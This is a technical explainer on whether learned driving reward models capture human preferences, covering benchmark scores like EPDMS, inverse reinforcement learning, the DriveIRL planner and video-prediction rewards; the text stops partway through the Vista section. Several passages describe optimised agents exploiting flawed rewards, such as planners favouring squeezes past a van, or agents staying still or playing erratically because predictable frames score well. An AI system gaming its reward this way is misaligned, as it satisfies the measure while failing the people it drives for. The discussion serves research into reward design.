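# Whether Learned Reward Models Capture Driving Preferences from Camera Observations

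## What a driving reward model is and what capturing preferences would mean

A driving reward model is a learned function that assigns a numerical score to a stretch of driving or a path that a car plans to follow. The score should be higher for driving that people would prefer. Developers of automated vehicles use these models to choose between candidate paths, to train driving software and to grade it afterwards. Some reward models use a short list of measurements, such as speed and the distance to the car in front. Others use camera images, which show things that the measurements usually miss, such as a van's hazard lights or a courier walking back to the driver's door.

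Suppose a delivery van has stopped at the kerb on a street with one lane in each direction, blocking most of its lane. The car behind it can wait, pull out partly into the oncoming lane to leave a wide gap, or squeeze past with its mirror a hand's width from the van. Few people would choose to squeeze past. Whether waiting is better than pulling out depends on the oncoming traffic, how far ahead the driver can see, and whether the van looks ready to leave.

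The car that someone is judging or controlling is the *ego vehicle*. Its *trajectory* is its path over a few seconds, given as positions at fixed times, for example eight positions half a second apart. A *policy* is whatever turns the current situation into an action, so a policy might wait behind vans on busy roads and pass them on empty ones. A *reward* is a number for each step of the drive, and the rewards along a trajectory τ add up to its total value:

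$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and R is the reward for moving from one situation to the next. Knox, Allievi and colleagues call G the utility function in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). Many driving reward models estimate a single value for the whole trajectory instead of a reward for each step. *Reinforcement learning* methods adjust a policy by trial and error to increase its expected total reward.

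Two kinds of human data come up often. A *demonstration* is a recording of someone driving, for example waiting four seconds and then going round the van. A *preference pair* is two trajectories for the same scene with a label for the better one, such as the wide pass and the squeeze, with the wide pass marked as preferred.

### Why developers learn rewards instead of writing them

Writing a driving reward by hand requires putting a number on every trade-off, such as how many seconds of waiting are worth twenty centimetres of extra gap. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) used driving as their example of a task where such trade-offs are hard to write down, and proposed inferring the reward from an expert's behaviour.

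Knox and colleagues list many things a driving reward should account for: progress, travel time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear, the passenger's experience and effects on people outside the car. The people with a stake range from passengers and cyclists to manufacturers and regulators, and the right weights may differ between regions. Even one attribute can be hard to measure in a way that matches preferences. If progress is measured as the share of the route completed, a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same on average as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though most passengers would surely prefer the second.

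Mistakes in how a reward weights different outcomes can produce absurd results. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car stuck behind a static obstacle under a reward that penalises lack of progress. If the reward deducts one point for each second of waiting and 50 points for a collision (invented numbers), waiting more than 50 seconds loses more points than crashing. Knox and colleagues were able to calculate totals for nine published driving rewards, and seven gave a higher total to a drive that crashes halfway than to a car that stays parked. Some of the rewards they reviewed also penalised any overlap with the opposite lane, which would count against every wide pass around an obstacle.

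Learning replaces guessed weights with weights fitted to data. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) fits them to demonstrations, assuming that people's driving tends to score well under the reward they care about. Other methods fit them to preference pairs. Knox and colleagues point out that the traditional methods learn only the weights on attributes that a person has already chosen. A neural network that works directly from richer input could avoid the need to choose attributes, but would make it harder to see what the reward depends on.

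### A written score meets the delivery van

Researchers still routinely train and compare learned models against hand-written scores. An older practice was to measure how far a planned path strays from the one the human drove. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced a widely used benchmark of the same name, argues that this penalises safe alternatives. If the recorded driver waited behind the van, a plan to pass it safely would be scored as many metres off.

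The benchmark instead simulates the plan for four seconds on a map of the scene and runs a set of checks. The result is the PDM Score, or PDMS, named after a rule-based planner called the Predictive Driver Model:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC stands for no at-fault collision and DAC for staying on the drivable area. Both are multipliers, so hitting another road user or leaving the road makes the score zero. The fraction is a weighted average of progress (EP), a time-to-collision check (TTC) and comfort (C). The weights follow earlier practice, and *NAVSIM* reports that equal weights would have left the top three places in its 2024 competition unchanged.

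The extended version, EPDMS, has more checks. *Hydra-MDP++* (2025), a paper about a planner that learns from rule-made scores, introduced several of them, and Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, set the form that the benchmark now uses:

$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \text{TLC} \times \text{DDC} \times \frac{5\,(\text{EP} + \text{TTC}) + 2\,(\text{LK} + \text{HC} + \text{EC})}{16}$$

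| Check | What it covers | Possible values | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | Collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault | 0, ½, 1 | Multiplier |
| DAC | Staying on the drivable area | 0, 1 | Multiplier |
| DDC | Driving against the lane's direction | 0, ½, 1 | Multiplier |
| TLC | Red lights | 0, 1 | Multiplier |
| EP | Progress compared with a reference planner | 0 to 1 | Weight 5 |
| TTC | Projected time to a collision | 0, 1 | Weight 5 |
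| LK | Lane keeping | 0, 1 | Weight 2 |
| HC | Smooth continuation of the motion so far | 0, 1 | Weight 2 |
| EC | Consistency between successive plans | 0, 1 | Weight 2 |

The lane-keeping rule can penalise a car for passing the van. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in their *Supplementary Material*, set LK to zero if the car's centre is more than 0.5 m from the nearest lane centre for more than 2 continuous seconds outside intersections. The time limit is meant to allow decisive lane changes. But a car 4.5 m long must travel 10.5 m to clear a van 6 m long, which takes 2.1 seconds at 5 m/s (18 km/h), not counting the swing out and back.

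Failing only LK lowers the score by 2/16, so an otherwise perfect pass scores 0.875. Losing 40% of the progress check lowers the score by the same amount, so an otherwise perfect plan that stays in the lane scores higher if it makes more than 60% of the reference progress. A car that rolls up to the van and stops there can make that much progress within four seconds.

The score can fall further if the car's centre crosses into the oncoming lane, because the driving-direction check (DDC) then applies. The check measures the greatest distance the car travels against traffic in any one second. A distance under 2 m carries no penalty, 2 to 6 m halves the entire score, and 6 m or more reduces it to zero. Suppose the lane is 3.5 m wide, the van 2 m and the car 1.9 m. A 20 cm gap then keeps the car's centre on its own side of the line, and a 1 m gap puts it across. The scores below assume that all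 the other checks are at 1 and that the reference planner gets past the van.

| Choice at the van | EP | LK | DDC | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still and wait | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Squeeze past at 5 m/s, 20 cm gap | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Pass at 5 m/s, 1 m gap | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0.44 |

The squeeze ranks first and the wide pass last. No check directly measures the sideways gap. The time-to-collision check might penalize the squeeze as the car swings out, but the squeeze would still score 0.56.

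Real recordings show the same kind of conflict. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) scored the human drivers in the benchmark's data, who were trained operators, and found that they failed lane keeping in 10% of training scenes and 13% of test scenes. In one example, a trajectory that briefly moves left to keep a safe buffer scores below one that stays in the lane and makes needlessly little progress. In 663 test pairs where lane keeping and progress pointed in opposite directions, the annotator preferred the human driver's path 91.7% of the time. This suggests that people decide such cases on something other than lane position. It doesn't prove that leaving the lane is usually right, because the only annotator was the paper's main author and the pairs include scenes where the human driver stayed in the lane.

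Cao and colleagues anticipated part of the problem and added a filter, which the formula used in *DriveCritic* leaves out. If the human in the recording scored zero on a check, every plan for that scene gets full marks on it. Their example is a driver who briefly enters the opposite lane to get round an obstacle. The filter can remove penalties for going round the van, but only if the recorded driver also went round it. The human score must also be exactly zero. If the driver passed at 5 m/s and got ½ for driving direction, the filter doesn't apply to that check, and a plan that copied the driver's path exactly would still lose half its score. The filter can also be too lenient, because a reckless swerve gets the same full marks for lane keeping as a careful one. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it may hide real failures, because human driving is an imperfect standard.

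Published EPDMS scores are not all computed with the same version of the filter. *DriveFuture* (2026) marks scores from before the official code was corrected with an asterisk, while *DriveWLA* (2026) uses the corrected evaluator and applies the filter to every check except EC.

### Three things that "captures preferences" can mean

A learned reward model might avoid these errors, since nobody has to fix a 0.5 m threshold in advance. Whether it does depends on what "captures preferences" means. People use the phrase to make at least three claims, which need different evidence.

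The weakest claim is that the reward model gives crashes lower scores than normal driving. Testing this requires recordings of both. A common measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen acceptable example scores higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one. Guessing gives 50%. The test is worth running because many hand-written rewards score a crash above a parked car. But a function that detected only contact with the van would pass perfectly, while giving the wide pass and the squeeze the same score.

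A stronger claim is that the reward model ranks plausible alternatives as experts do. When none of the options ends in a crash, the model should still score the wide pass above the squeeze, and above or below waiting, whenever experienced drivers would. Testing this requires experts to compare alternatives within one scene, because otherwise a model could do well by scoring quiet streets high and busy ones low. Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the preferred trajectory gets the higher score. When experts rank more than two options, rank correlation measures how closely the model's ranking matches theirs. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones, and negative for opposed ones.

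The most demanding claim is that the reward still favours good driving after a system has been optimised against it. A planner that searches thousands of candidate paths for the highest score will tend to find paths that the reward scores too highly. Suppose the path with the wider gap was preferred in every pair. A model could order all of those pairs correctly by learning that a wider gap is always better, but a planner using that model might then drive along the far kerb. Knox and colleagues connect this problem with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good proxy once it becomes a target. Testing the claim requires optimising a system against the reward and then judging its driving by something else, such as new expert judgements or collision counts.

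A planner's ranking can also depend on whether testing is open-loop, which scores a plan against a recording, or closed-loop, which lets the plan change what happens next. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared PDMS with closed-loop driving scores for eight planners and found a rank correlation of 0.90. That is high, but eight planners is a small sample, and SafeDrive fell from third place to fifth despite having the best collision and road-boundary results. Wang and colleagues attribute its drop to caution, which the closed-loop test penalises as slow driving.

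Success after optimisation does not establish the ordering claim either. If a reward ranks the wide pass first and a crash second, ahead of waiting, the car would drive well while the wide pass is available. If an oncoming bus blocked the wide pass, the same reward would favour crashing over waiting.

### The missing answer key

All three claims are hard to test because, as Knox and colleagues point out, there is no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true utility function, and nobody knows it for driving. In a toy problem, a researcher can write down the true reward, hide it from the learning algorithm and compare it with the learned reward at the end. Nobody can write down the true reward for going round the van. Abbeel and Ng's method finds a policy that performs close to the expert, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, but they say that it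 may never recover that reward. Driving as well as the expert is therefore weak evidence that the inferred reward is right.

It is not obvious that driving has a single true utility function. The passenger who is late, the cyclist coming the other way and the courier unloading boxes may want different things from the same car, so choosing any one utility function means deciding whose interests count and by how much. Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well a utility function meets such interests.

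Researchers can test parts of the answer. People are bad at scoring trajectories consistently, but they can sometimes easily say which of two is better, and a reward that contradicts a clear consensus has a flaw. Knox and colleagues base some of their sanity checks for rewards on such comparisons. A single clear disagreement reveals a flaw but not how serious it is, and even a thousand agreements don't guarantee agreement in the next scene. Expert labels also reflect the habits of the people who gave them. If one instructor would wait behind the van and another would go round it, the second will mark a reward model wrong for agreeing with the first.

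## Inferring a reward from recorded driving

Recorded driving provides plentiful evidence of what drivers prefer without anyone having to ask them. A recording might show that a driver left a wide gap when passing a van, but not which other options the driver considered or how much worse they seemed. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to fill in this missing information by inferring a reward.

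The simpler alternative is to copy the driver, which the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes as behaviour cloning. Software learns which action goes with which situation. Small errors then add up and carry the car into situations that the recordings never covered, where its actions are less reliable. Basic cloning also produces an action without scoring the alternatives, so it can't be used to judge whether squeezing past a van is worse than waiting. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), slight changes in the surroundings can also make a copied policy unusable, while the reward behind it may still apply.

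### The basic loop

Brown, in *Inverse RL and Reward Learning from Preferences*, a set of lecture slides, describes IRL as a loop: guess a reward, find the behaviour that does best under it, compare that with the demonstrations, and update the guess. For short driving trajectories, the loop usually looks like this:

1. Choose features, which are measurements of a trajectory that might matter to drivers.
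2. Propose trajectories that the driver could have taken in the same scene.
3. Score each proposal with the current reward.
4. Compare the proposals that score well with what the driver did.
5. Adjust the reward to favour the driver's choice, and return to step 3.

The features limit what the reward can express. In *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020) learned rewards from cars driving in roundabouts. Their features were the difference from the speed limit, forward and sideways acceleration, jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) and two measures of closeness to another car.

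For the van scene, two invented features are enough. Progress runs from 0 to 1, and so does clearance, which is higher when the car keeps more space from the van. The wide pass has progress 0.9 and clearance 0.6, waiting has 0.1 and 1.0, and the squeeze has 1.0 and 0.1. A linear reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

$$R(\tau) = w_1\,\text{progress}(\tau) + w_2\,\text{clearance}(\tau)$$

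Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features. Their method looks for a policy whose average features match the expert's. If the features are progress and clearance, a learner that matches the expert's average on both earns the same reward as the expert whatever the weights are, so the method can succeed without finding the right weights.

Maximum-margin methods, as Oh describes them in lecture slides, instead look for small weights under which the demonstrated trajectory outscores every alternative by a set margin. If the driver chose the wide pass and the margin is 1, the smallest weights that work are 2.5 for each feature. The wide pass then scores 3.75, and the other two options score 2.75.

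If a second driver meets the same van and waits, no set of weights can rank both the wide pass above waiting and waiting above the wide pass. The method can penalize violations of these rankings instead of forbidding them, but *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes such conflicts as a significant drawback. According to the paper, they often arise when people behave imperfectly or when the model leaves out part of what influences them.

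### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart and colleagues dropped the requirement that the driver's choice must win. In their model, drivers usually choose trajectories with high rewards and sometimes choose others. The probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{R(\tau')}}$$

The sum is over all trajectories available in the scene. Two trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

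The name comes from how Ziebart and colleagues derived the formula. Many probability distributions over paths have the same average features as the demonstrations, but some favour particular paths more than matching those averages requires. To avoid adding such preferences, they chose the matching distribution with the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. With linear rewards, that distribution has the exponential form above.

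Here are the probabilities for the van with both weights at 1:

| Trajectory | Progress | Clearance | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide pass | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.43 |
| Wait | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.00 | 0.29 |
| Squeeze | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 3.00 | 0.29 |

Training raises the probability of what the driver did. For one demonstration τ*, the quantity to maximise is the logarithm of its probability:

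$$\log P(\tau^*) = R(\tau^*) - \log \sum_{\tau'} e^{R(\tau')}$$

The gradient shows how this quantity changes with each weight. With a linear reward, it is the demonstrated features minus the features that the model expects:

$$\nabla_w \log P(\tau^*) = f(\tau^*) - \sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\,f(\tau')$$

Under the model above, expected progress is 0.43 × 0.9 + 0.29 × 0.1 + 0.29 × 1.0, or about 0.70, and expected clearance is about 0.57. If the driver chose the wide pass, the gradient is 0.9 − 0.70 = +0.20 for progress and 0.6 − 0.57 = +0.03 for clearance. Progress was higher than its expected value, so its weight should rise. Clearance was close to its expected value, so its weight should barely change.

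Adding the gradient to the weights gives 1.20 and 1.03. The probability of the wide pass rises from 0.43 to 0.44, and that of waiting falls from 0.29 to 0.26. But the probability of the squeeze also rises slightly, to 0.30, because it makes even more progress than the wide pass. Further steps eventually undo this rise by increasing the weight on clearance.

With only this one recording, the weights would keep growing, since larger weights can always push the probability of the wide pass closer to 1. Developers often prevent this by penalising large weights. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026), which uses the same kind of model for small one-person vehicles, penalises the sum of squared weights.

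The weights converge when drivers disagree. Suppose that of ten drivers who meet the van, six pass wide, three wait and one squeezes past. Their average progress and average clearance are both 0.67. The model matches these averages when the weights are about 2.95 for progress and 4.17 for clearance, which gives the three choices probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

In this example, the reward reproduces how often drivers chose each option. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) makes the general point that the logarithm of the choice probabilities is itself a reward that explains the choices perfectly. So a high reward means that drivers tend to choose an option. Inferring that people prefer that option requires assuming that drivers tend to do what people prefer, which fails when drivers make mistakes. Wu and colleagues also note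 that their method doesn't model differences between drivers, and that the result is an average over everyone in the data.

### The alternatives affect the answer

A real car can follow an unlimited number of trajectories, so the sum in the formula cannot be computed exactly. Wu and colleagues approximate it with a sample of trajectories. Their sampler finds collision-free paths, smooths them so a car can follow them, and combines them with different speeds.

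The choice of sample can change what the model learns. Suppose the sampler produces three nearly identical squeezes, one wide pass and one wait. With both weights at 1, the three squeezes together have a probability of 0.55. The expected progress rises to 0.81 and the expected clearance falls to 0.40. The driver again chooses the wide pass, which now gives a gradient of +0.09 for progress and +0.20 for clearance. The update therefore mainly raises the weight on clearance, whereas with the earlier sample the same choice mainly raised the weight on progress.

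Wu and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing the range of feature values into bins and resampling so that each bin holds roughly the same number of trajectories. They also sample only collision-free paths, so the reward is never trained to rank a crash below another path, and the training gives no direct evidence of how it would score a crash.

Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum-entropy IRL on route choices. They collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. The features described road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. On 7,403 test trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route on average, against 75.3% for a maximum-margin method and 72.4% for choosing the fastest route. The improvement was statistically significant but modest. The test measured only how well the model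 predicted the drivers' routes, which are not necessarily the ones passengers would prefer.

### Many rewards explain the same driving

If every trajectory has the same reward, such as zero, then every trajectory is optimal, including the driver's. Ng and Russell described the whole set of rewards that make a given policy optimal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and the set always includes these useless constant rewards.

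Maximum-entropy IRL rules out some of them. A constant reward would make all three options at the van equally likely, which doesn't fit ten drivers who split six, three and one. Zhu and Zhao (2021), in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, go further and write that the maximum-entropy principle eliminated the ambiguity. This is too strong, because adding the same constant c to every trajectory in a scene still changes nothing:

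$$\frac{e^{R(\tau)+c}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{R(\tau')+c}} = \frac{e^{c}\,e^{R(\tau)}}{e^{c}\sum_{\tau'} e^{R(\tau')}} = P(\tau)$$

Adding the same constant to every score leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so scores of 11.5, 11.1 and 11.1 at the van give the same probabilities as 1.5, 1.1 and 1.1. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that no other change to the scores has this property. If the model of how drivers choose is right, and enough of them face the same scene, their choices therefore fix the differences between the scores. For example, if drivers choose the wide pass twice as often as waiting, its score is higher by log 2, or about 0.69.

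The size of the differences depends on an assumption about how consistent drivers are. Many versions of the model use exp(βR), where a higher β means that drivers choose the best option more reliably. Doubling β and halving the reward gives identical probabilities, so we can't use the data to distinguish strong preferences followed inconsistently from weak ones followed consistently. Wu and colleagues set β to 1. A different positive value would have changed the size of the rewards but not their ranking.

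Rewards for individual steps are harder to determine. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain why with a counting argument in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. With n situations and k actions in each, there are n × k unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so behaviour provides only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves one number undetermined for every situation, even with perfect knowledge of how the driver behaves.

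Those numbers are free because it is difficult to separate an immediate reward from the value of what comes later. A driver might pass the van because passing is itself rewarding, or because being in front of the van leads to later rewards. Moving one point of reward from after the pass to the pass itself needn't change what a driver planning the whole trip would do. But it adds one point to the four-second total of every trajectory that gets past the van. Adding up step rewards over a short clip can therefore rank trajectories differently under the two versions, although both explain the driving equally well.

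Even adding a constant to the reward at every step can change how trajectories compare. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, notes that this is harmless only when the length of the episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. If one trajectory ends in a crash after one second and another waits for four seconds, an extra point per second adds one point to the first and four to the second.

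The same review warns that a learned reward can reflect factors missing from the features, not just preferences. For example, a traveller who seems to prefer staying at home may have children to look after. Similarly, drivers might wait at the van because a bus is coming the other way. If no feature describes oncoming traffic, training will fit the waiting using the available features, probably by raising the weight on clearance. The reward would then favour waiting at the van even when nothing is coming. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't fix this, but an input that shows the bus might.

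### Scores from different scenes

Each scene's scores can include a different constant, so comparing scores between scenes is risky. Suppose the good trajectory in the van scene scores 1.5 and the poor one 1.1, while in another scene the good trajectory scores 3 and the poor one 0. Pairwise accuracy within each scene is 100%, and so is the AUC, because both good trajectories score above both poor ones. Adding 10 to both scores in the van scene leaves the pairwise accuracy and the training loss unchanged, but the AUC falls to 75% because the poor trajectory in the van scene now scores above the good one in the other scene.

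A neural network that receives information about the scene can produce such shifts, and nothing in the training discourages them. A linear reward has less freedom because it uses the same weights in every scene. If a feature such as the number of lanes has the same value for every trajectory in a scene, its demonstrated value equals its expected value, so the gradient for its weight is zero in that scene. The weight keeps its initial value unless a penalty or another kind of training changes it.

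Shared weights don't make scores comparable across scenes either. With both weights at 1, stopping at a red light might have progress 0 and clearance 1, for a reward of 1.0. This is lower than the 1.1 for squeezing past the van, although stopping is the only acceptable choice at the light. Training didn't correct this because it compared each option only with others in the same scene.

Tests of such a reward should therefore compare trajectories within a scene and then average the results across scenes. A fixed threshold, such as flagging every drive that scores below 2, has the same problem as the pooled AUC. Both can work only if something else puts scores from different scenes on a common scale.

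Researchers can set a baseline for the reward by assuming that one action in every situation has a known reward, often zero. Kang (2026) describes this approach, which comes from economics, in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. In a well-known study of bus maintenance, this "anchor action" was replacing the engine. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) allows a more general rule that fixes the average reward in each situation.

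A developer could give a gentle stop a reward of zero in every scene, so that scores measured how much better or worse a drive was than stopping gently. That scale would be usable, but equal scores in different scenes still wouldn't mean equally good driving, because a gentle stop is sensible behind a van and dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway. Asking people to rate drives from many scenes on one scale, or to compare drives across scenes, would provide evidence that the demonstrations lack.

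### DriveIRL on the Las Vegas Strip

In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues at Motional, an automated vehicle company, used a reward of this kind in a planner that drove a real car. The planner, DriveIRL, generates trajectories, removes unsafe ones and scores the rest with a learned model. They describe it as the first IRL planner to drive a car in dense city traffic.

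The generator usually produces 50 to 150 trajectories. Each follows the planned route at a constant acceleration between −5 m/s² (hard braking) and 1.5 m/s² (moderate acceleration). If the car has drifted from the centre of the lane, each trajectory leads it back.

The safety filter then simulates the car following a trajectory for one second before braking firmly, while every other vehicle brakes hard. It discards the trajectory if the gap to the vehicle ahead ever falls below 1.5 m.

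The scorer is a small neural network with about 88,700 adjustable parameters. It doesn't receive camera images. A separate perception system has already turned the surroundings into boxes with a type, a position and a speed, and a detailed map supplies the lanes, traffic lights and speed limits. From these, the software computes six groups of features:

- the time to a possible collision
- the distance to the vehicle ahead and its speed
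- the greatest jerk
- the greatest sideways acceleration
- the trajectory joined to the car's last second of motion
- the speed compared with the limit

The network turns each group into a number between −1 and 1, taking the other groups into account, then adds the numbers using learned weights. A courier walking back to the van could appear as a pedestrian's box, but this input cannot represent the hazard lights.

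Phan-Minh and colleagues trained the model using maximum-entropy IRL with two changes. They gave more weight to scenes where the model assigned a low probability to the driver's choice. They also treated the safe proposal closest to the human's path as the demonstration, because the exact path is almost never among the proposals. When they used the exact path instead, the comfort score fell from 0.84 to 0.55 and the collision rate rose from 0.1% to 1.2%. When the closest proposal was allowed to be unsafe, the collision rate was 3.6%.

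The data consisted of 182,032 scenes of skilled drivers in Las Vegas, each 11 seconds long, for a total of about 556 hours. Three fifths of the scenes were for training and the rest for validation and testing. The main aim was to learn how to follow other vehicles, so the researchers removed scenes where the driver changed lanes or moved far from the lane. In nearly 90% of the remaining scenes the car drove straight, and in 29% it didn't move at all. The filtering probably removed many wide passes, and the generator steers every proposal back to the route, so DriveIRL had little chance to learn about the van.

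Phan-Minh and colleagues tested the planner in simulation on 3,000 scenes. It drove for 10 seconds in each while the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements without reacting to it. They compared it with two simple planners. One, the Intelligent Driver Model, uses a fixed formula to adjust its speed to the vehicle ahead. The other follows the lane at constant speed.

| Planner | Safety | Comfort | Progress | Distance from human path | Collision rate |
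|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 0.930 | 0.815 | 0.971 | 2.20 m | 0.1% |
| DriveIRL without filter | 0.916 | 0.830 | 0.986 | 2.35 m | 0.3% |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.891 | 0.898 | 0.987 | 4.48 m | 0.5% |
| Constant speed | 0.669 | 0.992 | 0.902 | 3.96 m | 16.1% |

The distances include a penalty when the car points in a different direction from the human's. DriveIRL stayed much closer to the human path than either comparison method. It had slightly fewer collisions than the Intelligent Driver Model, but its ride was less comfortable. The progress score is easy to satisfy, since it requires only that the car move more than 1 m towards its goal and stay within 4 m of the route.

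None of these measures uses a person's judgement of which of two trajectories was better. The safety and comfort scores are hand-written checks, with thresholds that the researchers took from expert driving and adjusted after road tests. Distance from the human path does reflect human behaviour, but it penalises good alternatives, a weakness that *NAVSIM* identified. It also depends only on the trajectory that the planner picked, so the scorer could rank the other 100 proposals in any order without changing the result.

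In a separate test, the scorer often didn't pick the most human-like proposal. In six-second scenes, the closest available proposal was on average 0.31 m from the human path, while DriveIRL's choice was 1.22 m away. Expert comparisons could have settled whether some of those choices were as good as the human's, as they may have been.

On the Las Vegas Strip, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles without the safety filter. The operator took over where required, and twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only where required, including at construction zones and bus stops. The published clips from the Strip and nearby streets also show an operator taking over when another car cut in sharply.

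In the road trial, a planner using a learned reward was able to choose usable trajectories in real traffic for several miles. The trial can't show how much the reward contributed, because no other planner drove the route and the generator had already ruled out most strange behaviour. The distances are also too short to tell whether the filter prevented the two unwanted takeovers.

Later trajectory scorers kept the same basic design but changed what they learned from. According to *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025), early systems learned to favour candidates close to the human driver's path, and later ones added rule-based scores for criteria such as safety and progress. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) trains on both.

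Distance from the human driver's recorded path is still a common test. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) ranks 133 candidate paths per scene and measures how far the chosen one is from the recorded path over six seconds. Its scorer picked the closest candidate in 12.1% of scenes. A variant did so in 12.7%, but its choices were farther from the human path on average. Which scorer is better therefore depends on the measure, and neither measure shows whether an expert would have objected to the paths that differed from the human's.

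## Scoring driving from video

DriveIRL's boxes and map left out the van's hazard lights. A front-facing camera records them, and its video also shows how the ego vehicle moved. The van moves across the frame when the ego vehicle pulls out and stops getting larger in the frame when the ego vehicle brakes. A reward model can therefore score a clip of a few seconds without a map, a speed reading or a predefined list of features.

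The model still needs to learn which clips should get low scores. One approach trains a model to predict video of skilled or ordinary driving, then gives low scores to clips it can't predict confidently. Another stages bad driving in a simulator and trains on the simulator's penalties. The two approaches can score the same clip differently, because unusual driving is often safe and a crash can be predictable.

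### Rewarding what a video model expects

Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a prediction-based method called VIPER. They first train a model on videos of experts to predict each frame from the frames before it. The reward for new behaviour is the logarithm of the probability that this model assigns to the frame that actually comes next:

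$$r_t = \ln p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t})$$

Here x is a video frame. A frame to which the model assigned a probability near one earns a reward near zero, and a very improbable frame earns a large negative reward. To make the calculation manageable, a network first compresses each frame into a small grid of codes, and the model predicts those codes from a limited number of recent frames. The method needs no labels or record of the expert's actions.

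Escontrela and colleagues used the reward to train software agents on 28 simulated tasks, none of which involved driving: 15 control problems, 7 Atari games and 6 robot-arm tasks. The agents came close to expert performance on the control problems. On the robot-arm tasks they did better than agents trained on the tasks' own rewards, which arrive only after long sequences of actions.

However, the most likely video can be atypical. Escontrela and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, which practically never happens. They therefore add a bonus for exploring varied behaviour, and without it the agents' behaviour collapsed.

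For driving there is a further problem, which is that the probability of a frame depends on the surroundings as well as the driver. If only one move could have produced the next frame, its probability splits into two factors:

$$p(\text{next frame}) = p(\text{move}) \times p(\text{view} \mid \text{move})$$

The first factor is how often experts make that move, and its logarithm is similar to the rewards that maximum-entropy IRL infers. The second is how predictable the view is after the move, which may be unrelated to driving quality.

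Suppose 60% of experts pull out from behind the van at a certain moment, and the road beyond it could look twelve equally likely ways. The frame that appears then has a probability of 0.6 × 1/12 = 0.05, for a reward of −3.0. Another 10% of experts are still rolling towards the van at that moment and will brake shortly. Their next view is certain to be the van's rear doors, so its probability is 0.10 and the reward is −2.3. A driver who is rolling forward and will never brake gets that higher reward too. The model may assign the impact itself a low probability, but the impact takes up only a few frames of the clip.

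Escontrela and colleagues had similar problems. At the robot arm's full frame rate, the video model gave high probabilities to an arm that stayed still, and the trained agents rarely moved. Using every fourth frame helped. In the Atari game Pong, the expert videos never showed the opponent scoring, so a point for the opponent put an unfamiliar number on the screen. Agents then tended to play erratically, and hiding the scoreboard from the video model made them more stable. Escontrela and colleagues warn that where events are partly random, agents may come to prefer states that the model can predict easily. Traffic is partly random, so a driving agent might prefer to stay stopped behind a parked van because that scene is very easy to predict.

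### Vista's reward from uncertainty

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained *Vista*, a *world model* that generates video of what might happen next, given a starting view and an action. They used about 1,735 hours of driving videos from YouTube, along with nuScenes, a smaller dataset that records the driver's actions. They also turned the model into a reward, based on the idea that a world model's predictions vary more when the action is unlike those in its training data.

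To score an action, they have the model start five predictions from different random noise, with the same starting view c and the same action a. The reward falls as the five predictions spread out:

$$R(c,a) = \exp\!\left[-\,\text{avg}\!\left(\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(D_m-\mu)^2\right)\right]$$

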